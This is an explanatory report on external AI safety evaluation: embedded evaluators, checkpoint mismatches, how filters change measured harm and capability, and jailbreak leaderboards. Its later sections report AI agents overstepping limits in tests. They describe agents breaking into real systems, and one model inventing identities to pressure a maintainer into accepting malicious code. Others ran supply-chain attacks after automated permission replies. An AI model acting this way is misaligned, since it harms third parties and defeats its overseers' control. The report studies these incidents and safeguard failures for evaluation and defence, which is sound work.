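Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included the models' raw chains of thought, which Anthropic had lacked for OpenAI's models a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute has also tested models before release, including early checkpoints of Claude Opus 5.

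Pressure for deeper access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies then signed a White House accord that also calls for independent auditors or evaluators.

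Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, and on 15 October it announced deeper access for METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

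METR is the only evaluator with this level of access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind.

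Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners and negotiate what they may look at, which banks do not do.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and plans another test of its monitoring. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly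 help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI will be able to see far more than an API user. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with records of training runs with the available reasoning, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. But the agreement covers only specified claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo finds no sign of sabotage, that finding will apply only to the models and periods it could examine.

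Critics think this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the promise has not been met. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

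As critics point out, this is not the access an employee has. Casual conversations and internal messages matter because they can alert evaluators to problems they did not know to ask about. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the agreement.

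### What readers can check

Giving an evaluator deep access does not give the public the same access, as became clear on 5 November, when METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Over about 11 weeks, METR received internal data from Anthropic and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

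METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it discloses at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

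Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of this. They have some reason to trust it, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and free use. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to argue that the models might have crossed the threshold.

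Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that expert judgement is enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may have learned to game it. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran a test correctly without knowing whether the test measures the right thing. Cotra proposes making the evidence itself public. The METR redactions show that much would have to change before companies agreed to that.

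### Why one report covers several versions

A developer starts testing a model before training is finished, because some tests take weeks and because it wants to know during training whether dangerous abilities are emerging. The results in a report may therefore come from several sets of weights.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested multiple snapshots that had been through broad safety training, multiple helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate, the version it intended to publish. In tests where the model acted as an agent, Anthropic sampled from each snapshot several times.

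This mixture separates what the model can do from what it will agree to do, and also guards against testing only a snapshot that happens to score low. Suppose three snapshots of Heron solve 40, 52 and 47 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the company releases the third. The 52 per cent score is useful for a cautious estimate of what Heron can do, but customers cannot use the snapshot that achieved it.

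Early versions can also be the right ones to test, because companies use models internally long before release and some of the worst failures may happen then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An early checkpoint may be the model that staff are using, though it is a poor substitute for the released model when the question concerns customers.

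METR's work at Anthropic shows how large the gap can be. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees with Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both figures come from informal polls and interviews, so they are rough at best, and the higher one describes a model that Anthropic had not released.

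### Two mismatches: o1 and Llama 4

OpenAI published a system card with the release of o1 in December 2024. Readers noticed that o1 appeared to do worse on some tests than o1-preview, the trial version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained online that the company had run its preparedness evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. He wrote that the released o1 was better.

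That explanation made o1 look more useful but made the card look less useful. If the earlier checkpoint was weaker, the tests may have understated what the released model could do, which is the dangerous kind of error in a test meant to detect harmful abilities. This doesn't mean o1 was dangerous. OpenAI's card described the results as a lower bound on risk, since better prompting or further training could bring out more abilities.

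The extent of the mismatch was also unclear. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results came from the final model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer. Roon's posts covered only some of the tests, so Mowshowitz's headline that the card is "not about o1" is an overstatement. Still, readers could not tell which scores came from the final model, and a label beside each score would have prevented the confusion.

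With Llama 4, the mismatch made the released model look better than it was. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The company announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score ranked second on the site, but Meta acknowledged in the announcement that it came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. When LMArena added the public version to the ranking, it came 32nd.

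Meta had disclosed the difference, but many people saw only the ranking. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The votes were still valid evidence about the customised version, but they provided very little evidence about the one Meta had released under the same name.

### When an earlier result still applies

Some results are more likely than others to hold for later versions. If an early checkpoint of Heron broke into a test network, the released version can very probably do so too, given the same tools and no filters. Later safety training may make it refuse without removing the ability, which fine-tuning can sometimes recover. An early success is therefore a reasonable lower bound on capability, unless the developer has evidence that later training removed the skill.

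An early failure is much weaker evidence of an upper limit, because the model usually goes on improving. It can still be useful if the margin is large. Suppose Heron's makers would worry if it solved 60 per cent of the hacking tasks, and an early checkpoint solved 20 per cent. If the remaining training had never added more than 10 points to their previous models, the final version would probably stay well below 60 per cent. If the checkpoint had scored 55 per cent, the final version could pass that threshold. Even the conclusion from the 20 per cent score assumes that the testers measured the checkpoint's full ability, which METR could not do with o1.

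A helpful-only variant of the finished model gives a better upper limit on what the released version can do than an early checkpoint does. It has had nearly all of the same training and should refuse less, so if it fails a serious test, the released version will probably fail too. The limit no longer holds if someone later gives the model better tools or trains it further.

Results about propensity carry over least well from one version to another. The last stages of training are often meant to change how a model responds to harmful requests, so the released model may refuse more or less often than an early version did. Even a modest update can change the results, as when Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.1 significantly better on misuse than Opus 4. Another update could make a model worse, and the developer would have to run the tests again to find out.

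A product can also change while its model stays the same. The system prompt probably explains most of the gap between Opus 5's results on the API and on claude.ai, so a later rewrite of that prompt could change those results. In July 2025 the Grok account on X, which runs on a model from the company xAI, posted praise for Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to code outside the model that had been active for 16 hours. Tests run on the model a month earlier would not have covered that change.

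Developers who use an API can often keep requesting a particular dated version of a model, so an old result may still apply to them. People who use the app normally get whichever version the company is running that day. OpenAI publishes separate documents for some updates. When an update has none, users have only the original report and may not know that the product has changed since the tests.

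## What do filters do to a measured result?

Filters make a product look safer than its model when testers send harmful requests, because they remove some of the answers the model would have given. They also make the product look less able than the model when testers measure ability, because they stop some tasks before the model can finish them. A short formula describes each effect, and most errors come from filling in a formula with numbers from different tests.

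### How much harm gets through

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the filter then misses what it wrote:

harmful answers that reach users = compliance rate × share of harmful answers the filter misses

Suppose Heron, the fictional model from the phishing example, complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the resulting answers. Out of 100 harmful requests, Heron answers 20 and the filter stops 19 of those answers, so one gets through, a rate of 1 per cent. If determined users then find wordings that cut the catch rate to 60 per cent, eight answers get through instead of one, even though Heron complies just as often as before.

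The filter's catch rate and the model's compliance rate can be combined only if they describe the same people making the same requests. A developer can measure a catch rate on ordinary traffic, where most people who want something harmful ask for it plainly, but compliance rates tend to come from deliberately difficult tests. Combining a 95 per cent catch rate from ordinary traffic with a 20 per cent compliance rate from difficult tests gives a figure that fits neither group. Heron would probably refuse ordinary users more often than it did in the tests, and determined users would get past the filter more often than ordinary users do.

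Even two rates from the same 100 requests can mislead. Suppose 80 of the requests are blunt and 20 are disguised. Heron refuses every blunt request and answers every disguised one, so it complies with 20 per cent. The filter flags all 80 blunt requests and 15 of the disguised ones, or 95 per cent in all. With that rate, the formula gives 1 per cent again, but five harmful answers reach the user. Most of the requests the filter flagged were ones Heron refused anyway. The formula should instead use the 75 per cent of Heron's actual answers that the filter caught. Real filters and models probably also miss many of the same requests, because a disguise that gets past one will often get past the other.

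The catch rate also depends on the type of content. In an extreme case from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to judge 1,040 responses to one kind of automated attack. The tool flagged three responses, none of them among the 48 in which the attack had worked. It detects toxic language, but most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in polite words. The researchers used the tool as a judge, but a product that relied on it as its only filter would have missed all 48.

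Many products have several filters, but their miss rates can be multiplied only if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, two filters that each miss 10 per cent of harmful answers will together miss 1 per cent. If they both miss the same answers, they will still miss 10 per cent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore treats a stack of safeguards as a group of detectors and examines what they have in common. It also tests nearly every defence against an attacker who knows how that defence works, because defences that held up against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted. A catch rate from a fixed set is best read as the filter's performance against attackers who have not studied it.

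Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 15 times has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 8 per cent per attempt, the chance is 71 per cent. Some testers now measure success over repeated attempts. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. These figures are not comparable with single-attempt rates, which would be lower for both models.

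### Blocked tasks and rerouted tasks

In a test of ability, a blocked task usually looks like a failed one. Suppose Heron solves 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks without a filter, and a filter then blocks 40 per cent of the tasks regardless of how hard they are. Heron can attempt only 60 out of every 100 and solves 70 per cent of those, so its score falls to 42 per cent. Some products pass blocked tasks to a weaker model instead. If that model solves 30 per cent of the 40 tasks it receives, it adds 12 points:

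score = share not blocked × first model's success rate + share blocked × second model's success rate

That gives 54 per cent. The same model can therefore have at least three different scores, depending on how the product and the tester treat blocked tasks.

| Treatment of blocked tasks | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, so none blocked | 70% | The first model's ability |
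| Count them as failures | 42% | A product that blocks |
| Pass them to the weaker model | 54% | A product made of two models |
| Leave them out of the count | 70% | The first model on permitted tasks |

The first and last rows match only because the filter in this example blocks tasks regardless of difficulty, and a real filter may not. If it blocked 40 tasks that Heron would have solved, the score would be 30 per cent with blocks counted as failures and 50 per cent with the blocked tasks left out. If it blocked all 30 tasks that Heron would have failed, plus ten others, those scores would be 60 per cent and 100 per cent. A reader who knows only the score and the share of blocked tasks can't work out the model's ability without assuming something about which tasks the filter blocked.

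Claude Fable 5 is a real example of rerouting, because its app sends flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Its filters flagged more than 99 per cent of the ExploitBench episodes, so for hacking the first half of the formula is almost zero and the score is close to that of Opus 4.8. On subjects where the filters rarely fire, the app's score would be close to Fable 5's own. The same app can therefore perform at two very different levels depending on the subject, and an average across subjects would not describe either level.

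The formula also oversimplifies long tasks. The Fable 5 filters took 27 turns on average to flag an episode, and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. By that point the stronger model may have done much of the work, and a fallback model that continues from there could do better than it would alone. A benchmark entry for a product with a fallback should therefore include the share of tasks the fallback model took over and at what point it did so.

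Rerouting also complicates the harm formula, because the second model may comply with a harmful request. Suppose Heron's filter checks requests before they reach Heron, catches 95 out of 100 harmful ones, and sends those 95 to an older model that complies with 10 per cent of them. Heron answers one of the five the filter misses, and the older model answers nine or ten. If the filter had blocked the 95 requests instead, there would have been one harmful answer rather than ten or eleven.

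That could still be a reasonable design if the older model's answers are much less useful to a criminal. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks measure risk as severity multiplied by likelihood instead of just counting failures. If a harmful answer from Heron did 20 times as much damage as one from the older model, the older model's nine or ten answers together would do at most half as much damage as Heron's one. However, it is difficult to find a defensible value for that multiplier.

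### Harmless requests

Filters also block harmless requests, and a test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect this. Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written requests about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart, and reports one score for harmful answers and another for needless refusals. A product that refused everything would get the best possible score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second.

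In real use, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless requests. If 100 of a million requests to Heron are harmful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Around 98 per cent of its flags will be mistakes. If Heron's maker announced that it had "blocked 5,000 attempts at misuse", it would overstate the true figure by a factor of more than 50, even though the filter had worked as designed.

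### Who made the refusal?

When a product refuses a request, the developer may want to know whether to credit the filter or the model. The answer can depend on which acts first. The simplest version of Heron complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests, whether or not the filter would catch them. If the filter checks Heron's answers, Heron refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and the filter stops 19 of the 20 harmful answers that remain. If the filter checks the requests first, it stops 95, and Heron refuses four of the remaining five. The product stops 99 of the 100 requests either way, but the filter appears to account for 19 of them when it acts second and 95 when it acts first.

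A fairer measure of the filter's contribution is the difference between the results with and without it, which is 19 in both cases. The same comparison measures the contribution of Heron's trained-in refusals. Assuming Heron would comply with every request without them, five harmful answers would get through instead of one.

Even this comparison can go wrong. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail are actually caused by it. In one set of comparisons, the guardrail produced a statistically significant benefit in three cases out of four, or in none, depending only on which text the test let it read in one internal slot during scoring. The attack, prompts, guardrail and judge were all the same. Stronger attacks, the usual remedy for tests that overstate a defence's benefit, would not have exposed the problem.

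Automatic scoring can also misclassify a filter's response. *What Counts as Attack Success?* examines one crude method that counts an attack as successful unless the response contains one of 37 set refusal phrases. If a product's filter returns only an error message, this method could count that message as a harmful answer and make the filter look useless.

### The Grok 4 card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows how much a reader can learn when a developer separates its products, and what remains hidden. Grok 4 is now several versions old, but few documents of the time set out results for the same model in two products side by side. One column covers the API and the other the consumer website.

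xAI sent both products thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, in six languages, and had another model grade the responses. Both answered 0.00 of them, which after rounding means fewer than one in 200. When the user added a jailbreak, the rate was still 0.00 on the API and 0.01 on the website. There is a third test for the API alone, in which the jailbreak came in the system prompt, because website users can't write one. It produced a rate of 0.01. A single column for "Grok 4" would have hidden the fact that this route exists in one product and not the other.

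The low rates had several causes. xAI trained the model to refuse, put a written refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, and added input filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse. According to xAI, the policy "greatly reduces" the response rate, but the card contains no rate without it. Anyone who runs the model under other instructions therefore can't tell whether the trained model alone would have answered 2 per cent of the requests or 40 per cent. The filters were not designed to catch hacking requests. xAI relied on the refusal policy for those because it judged that the model was still much weaker than human professionals at complete attacks.

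The near-zero rates also come from chat. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that require tools, the API version completed or answered 14 per cent of requests without any jailbreak. The safeguards that stopped almost every harmful question were noticeably less effective against requests to carry out tasks.

xAI removed the safeguards to test knowledge that could help with weapons. On a test of practical virology, the API version scored 60 per cent and the website version 71, against 22 per cent for human experts. With safeguards off, filters can't explain the 11-point gap, so something else must have differed between the two set-ups. xAI offers no explanation. The comparison is a useful warning against attributing every difference between two products to their filters.

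### Publishing results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from both before and after mitigations are applied, because either alone can mislead. Their "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, much like a helpful-only variant. Testing it estimates what an adversary could do after beating every safeguard or stealing the weights. Testing the "post-mitigation" model, which has its refusals and filters, indicates what an adversary can obtain through normal access.

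The two results can combine in four ways. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and reliably refuses harmful requests is likely to be safe to release in any form, even as downloadable weights. If it lacks the abilities but refuses unreliably, release may still be safe, though the developer should fix the safeguards before building a more capable model. A model that has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably may be suitable for an API, provided that the developer protects the weights and is very careful about letting customers fine-tune it. If a model has dangerous abilities and refuses unreliably, Bowen and colleagues would not allow any release until the developer had strengthened the safeguards.

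Few developers at the time published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for its o1 model, though the same system card left readers unsure which version it had tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) later credited OpenAI with assessing risks on pre-mitigation models. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for its weapons tests but did not define the term. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Meta described some hacking tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

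In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the idea on four models from 2024. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured ability with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
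|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Both columns are needed to tell o1, GPT-4o and Gemini apart, because o1 looks the same as GPT-4o on knowledge and the same as Gemini on refusals. FAR.AI set thresholds of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, and concluded that o1 seemed suitable for a controlled API, that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, and that the other two models posed less risk even with wider access.

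FAR.AI acknowledges that both thresholds are arbitrary. Lowering the first to 50 per cent would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the same group as o1. Answering chemistry questions is also far from being able to guide someone through making a weapon. Gemini shows why the ability column still matters. Bowen and colleagues note that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, which made its refusals easy to remove. Its low compliance rate therefore offered little reassurance, and the case for its safety rested mostly on its apparently limited ability in chemistry.

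Two results are still not enough to isolate a filter's effect, because the "post-mitigation" result combines the effects of trained-in refusals and filters. Heron's maker would need a third result, from the released model without its filter. Out of 100 harmful requests, a helpful-only variant might comply with nearly all, the released model without its filter with 20, and the full product with one. The drop to 20 is the effect of training, and the drop from 20 to one is the effect of the filter. A customer who runs the model with a different filter needs the middle figure. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 without its real-time filters provide such a figure.

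### What does the Safety Index rank?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety ranking on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. The index combines five evaluations, including the company's own versions of Fortress and a new set of adversarial requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse, and leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. Industry partners identified the harms of most concern, and some of those partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also make models.

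Each score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and refusals count for more. Filters can therefore raise the score even when they block some harmless requests. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals had twice the weight. A model that refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests and answers 95 per cent of harmless ones would score 85. If a filter raised refusals of harmful requests to 98 per cent but cut answers to harmless ones to 85 per cent, the score would be about 94.

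Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, with whatever filters run there. It runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. The ranking therefore compares some complete services with some models run without filters. Artificial Analysis says the test simulates how a motivated actor could approach each model. This is a fair reason, because someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can download it and leave the filters out, while a user of a proprietary model has to get past them.

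The index is much weaker as a ranking of how well developers have trained their models to refuse, since a proprietary model could place above an open-weight one purely because of its filters. It is also a doubtful guide for a business that intends to run an open-weight model behind its own filter. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B, both from late 2024, earned the grade "Fair" through the API and "Good" with output moderation added. An index that tested them only without that moderation would have ranked each a grade below what a customer could achieve by adding it.

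Some customers need the result for the bare model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model itself will "want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in." The index tests open-weight models the right way for that company, but the proprietary scores beside them are not results for bare models.

Artificial Analysis also usefully separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, but an API filter can stop requests before the model sees them. Heron's filter stopped 95 requests this way, and any that the model would also have refused aren't counted as refusals by the model. A low share of refusals by the model therefore doesn't show that it would have complied with the filtered requests. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to run the proprietary models with their filters off, which only the developers can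 arrange.

### A better score and a safer system

Safeguards differ widely between products. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026) described a test of four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, covering weapons and hacking. FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. It found 448 of them for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The zeros are impressive, but they apply to publicly documented techniques, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. Counting universal jailbreaks also reveals a risk that an average success rate conceals. If one attack in 1,000 works on most requests, the average will be tiny, but anyone who learns of that attack will succeed most of the time.

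A product that stops such attacks is safer than it was, but its score doesn't show whether the public is safer, because that depends on what people do after the product turns them away. Cisco Talos, a security research group, watched an attacker give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which complied. In another case, a model objected to what a user was doing, which was running attacks to knock websites offline, but by then the attacker had already built the tools.

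To illustrate how large this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose 100 people ask Heron for criminal help and a better filter cuts the number who get it from eight to one. In both cases, half of those refused then try an unguarded model, which helps 80 per cent of them. The number who get help from either model falls from about 45 to about 41, a drop of less than a tenth, even though Heron's own rate falls by seven-eighths. If the alternative were much weaker than Heron, the improvement would matter far more than that comparison suggests, because those who switched would get poorer help. The value of a filter therefore depends partly on how much more capable its model is than the unfiltered models anyone can use.

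Scores can also understate protection. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Both can matter a great deal against someone who keeps trying. If Heron's maker closed an attacker's account after three attempts, the 14 per cent chance of success over 15 attempts would fall to 3 per cent, provided the attacker couldn't open another.

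## What do tests with the safeguards off say about real use?

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack a simulated network when some of the agents went onto the live internet and targeted real people. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. After AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, OpenAI responded that the test conditions did not reflect how its models normally run. Developers often say this about tests with the safeguards off. It is true of the public product, but people also run these models with fewer filters.

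### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. Each agent had to get through the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To find the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

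Most runs went as intended, but in 10 runs an agent went beyond the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

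Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That gives rates of 9 in 43 runs (21 per cent) for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 (3 per cent) for Sol, but these rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, so a repeat of the same test could produce a very different total.

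AISI also made mistakes that probably encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. But some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not previously thought that models with alignment training needed such rules.

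AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and concludes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts". It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### How much do the developers and AISI disagree?

OpenAI wrote that its models had run in "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment". The same post covers another incident, at the security testing company Irregular. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson making the same point about ordinary use in that case. Anthropic's statement on the AISI incident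 instead called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

AISI agrees with OpenAI about the facts. It says that the public does not get models that combine open internet access with disabled classifiers, and that it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It differs mainly in concluding that harm can now come from capable agents in research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public products. OpenAI did not dismiss the incidents, and promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and reduced safeguards.

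### Two sets of figures for GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulated version of the problem and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. The agents could not reach any real system, because other language models wrote all the responses to their tool calls. Each agent faced a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and appeared to have internet access by accident. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the exercise. These attacks reach victims through software they already trust.

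OpenAI published one set of results in its system card for Astra on 3 September, and AISI published another on 28 September, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Result | Model | Instructions about the internet | Cyber classifiers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 499 runs (12%) | GPT-6 Astra | None | Not stated | OpenAI |
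| 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | GPT-6 Astra | Explicitly off limits | Not stated | OpenAI |
| 29.2% of runs | GPT-6 Astra | Apparently the wording before AISI tightened it | Off | Help Net Security |
| 6.3% of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently the same | Off | Help Net Security |
| No runs | GPT-5.5 | Apparently the same | Off | Help Net Security |

The 12 per cent and 29.2 per cent figures seem to measure the same behaviour in the same model, and neither source explains the gap. AISI may have counted attacks differently the second time, or used more of the challenges that tend to provoke them. Both figures come from tests before Astra's release, though someone who saw them in the news could easily conclude that the model had become worse during September. Each figure needs a description of the test that produced it, and an average of the two would not represent either test.

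Comparisons within each set are more useful. When AISI explicitly told Astra that the internet was off limits, the rate fell from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent, a factor of 30. In the later results, the rates for Astra and Sol differed by less than a factor of five. At least in this simulation, the wording of the instructions made more difference than the choice between those two models. Anyone who uses such an agent for security work therefore has good reason to spell out its limits, though this does not always work, as there were still two attacks in 500 runs.

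The simulation also had no person to refuse requests. Astra tried to ask for permission in 81 per cent of cases and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes went ahead on that basis, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human supervisor would presumably have refused some of Astra's requests, so the simulation probably overstates how many attacks a supervised Astra would complete. The automated reply may be quite realistic for an agent that runs overnight with nobody watching.

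OpenAI's own "honeypot" tests, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), put the two models in the opposite order. These tests place a tempting but unauthorised target next to a very hard hacking task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the unauthorised target in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. One possible explanation is that Astra is better than Sol at respecting stated limits, but not at working out unstated ones. AISI's result of 2 in 500 would fit this explanation, which nobody has tested directly. For now, any claim that Astra is safer or more dangerous than Sol has to specify the test.

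AISI names one limitation above the others, which is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

### Where the developers' reply holds

The reply is strongest for the public product. Anthropic checked it against incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber filters that Anthropic puts on its released products.

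Anthropic later ran the transcripts of the three main incidents through the filters from its public model Claude Fable 5. The filters flagged each one almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic gave them only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. OpenAI similarly believes, based on its own retrospective testing, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented its agents' breach of Hugging Face that same month.

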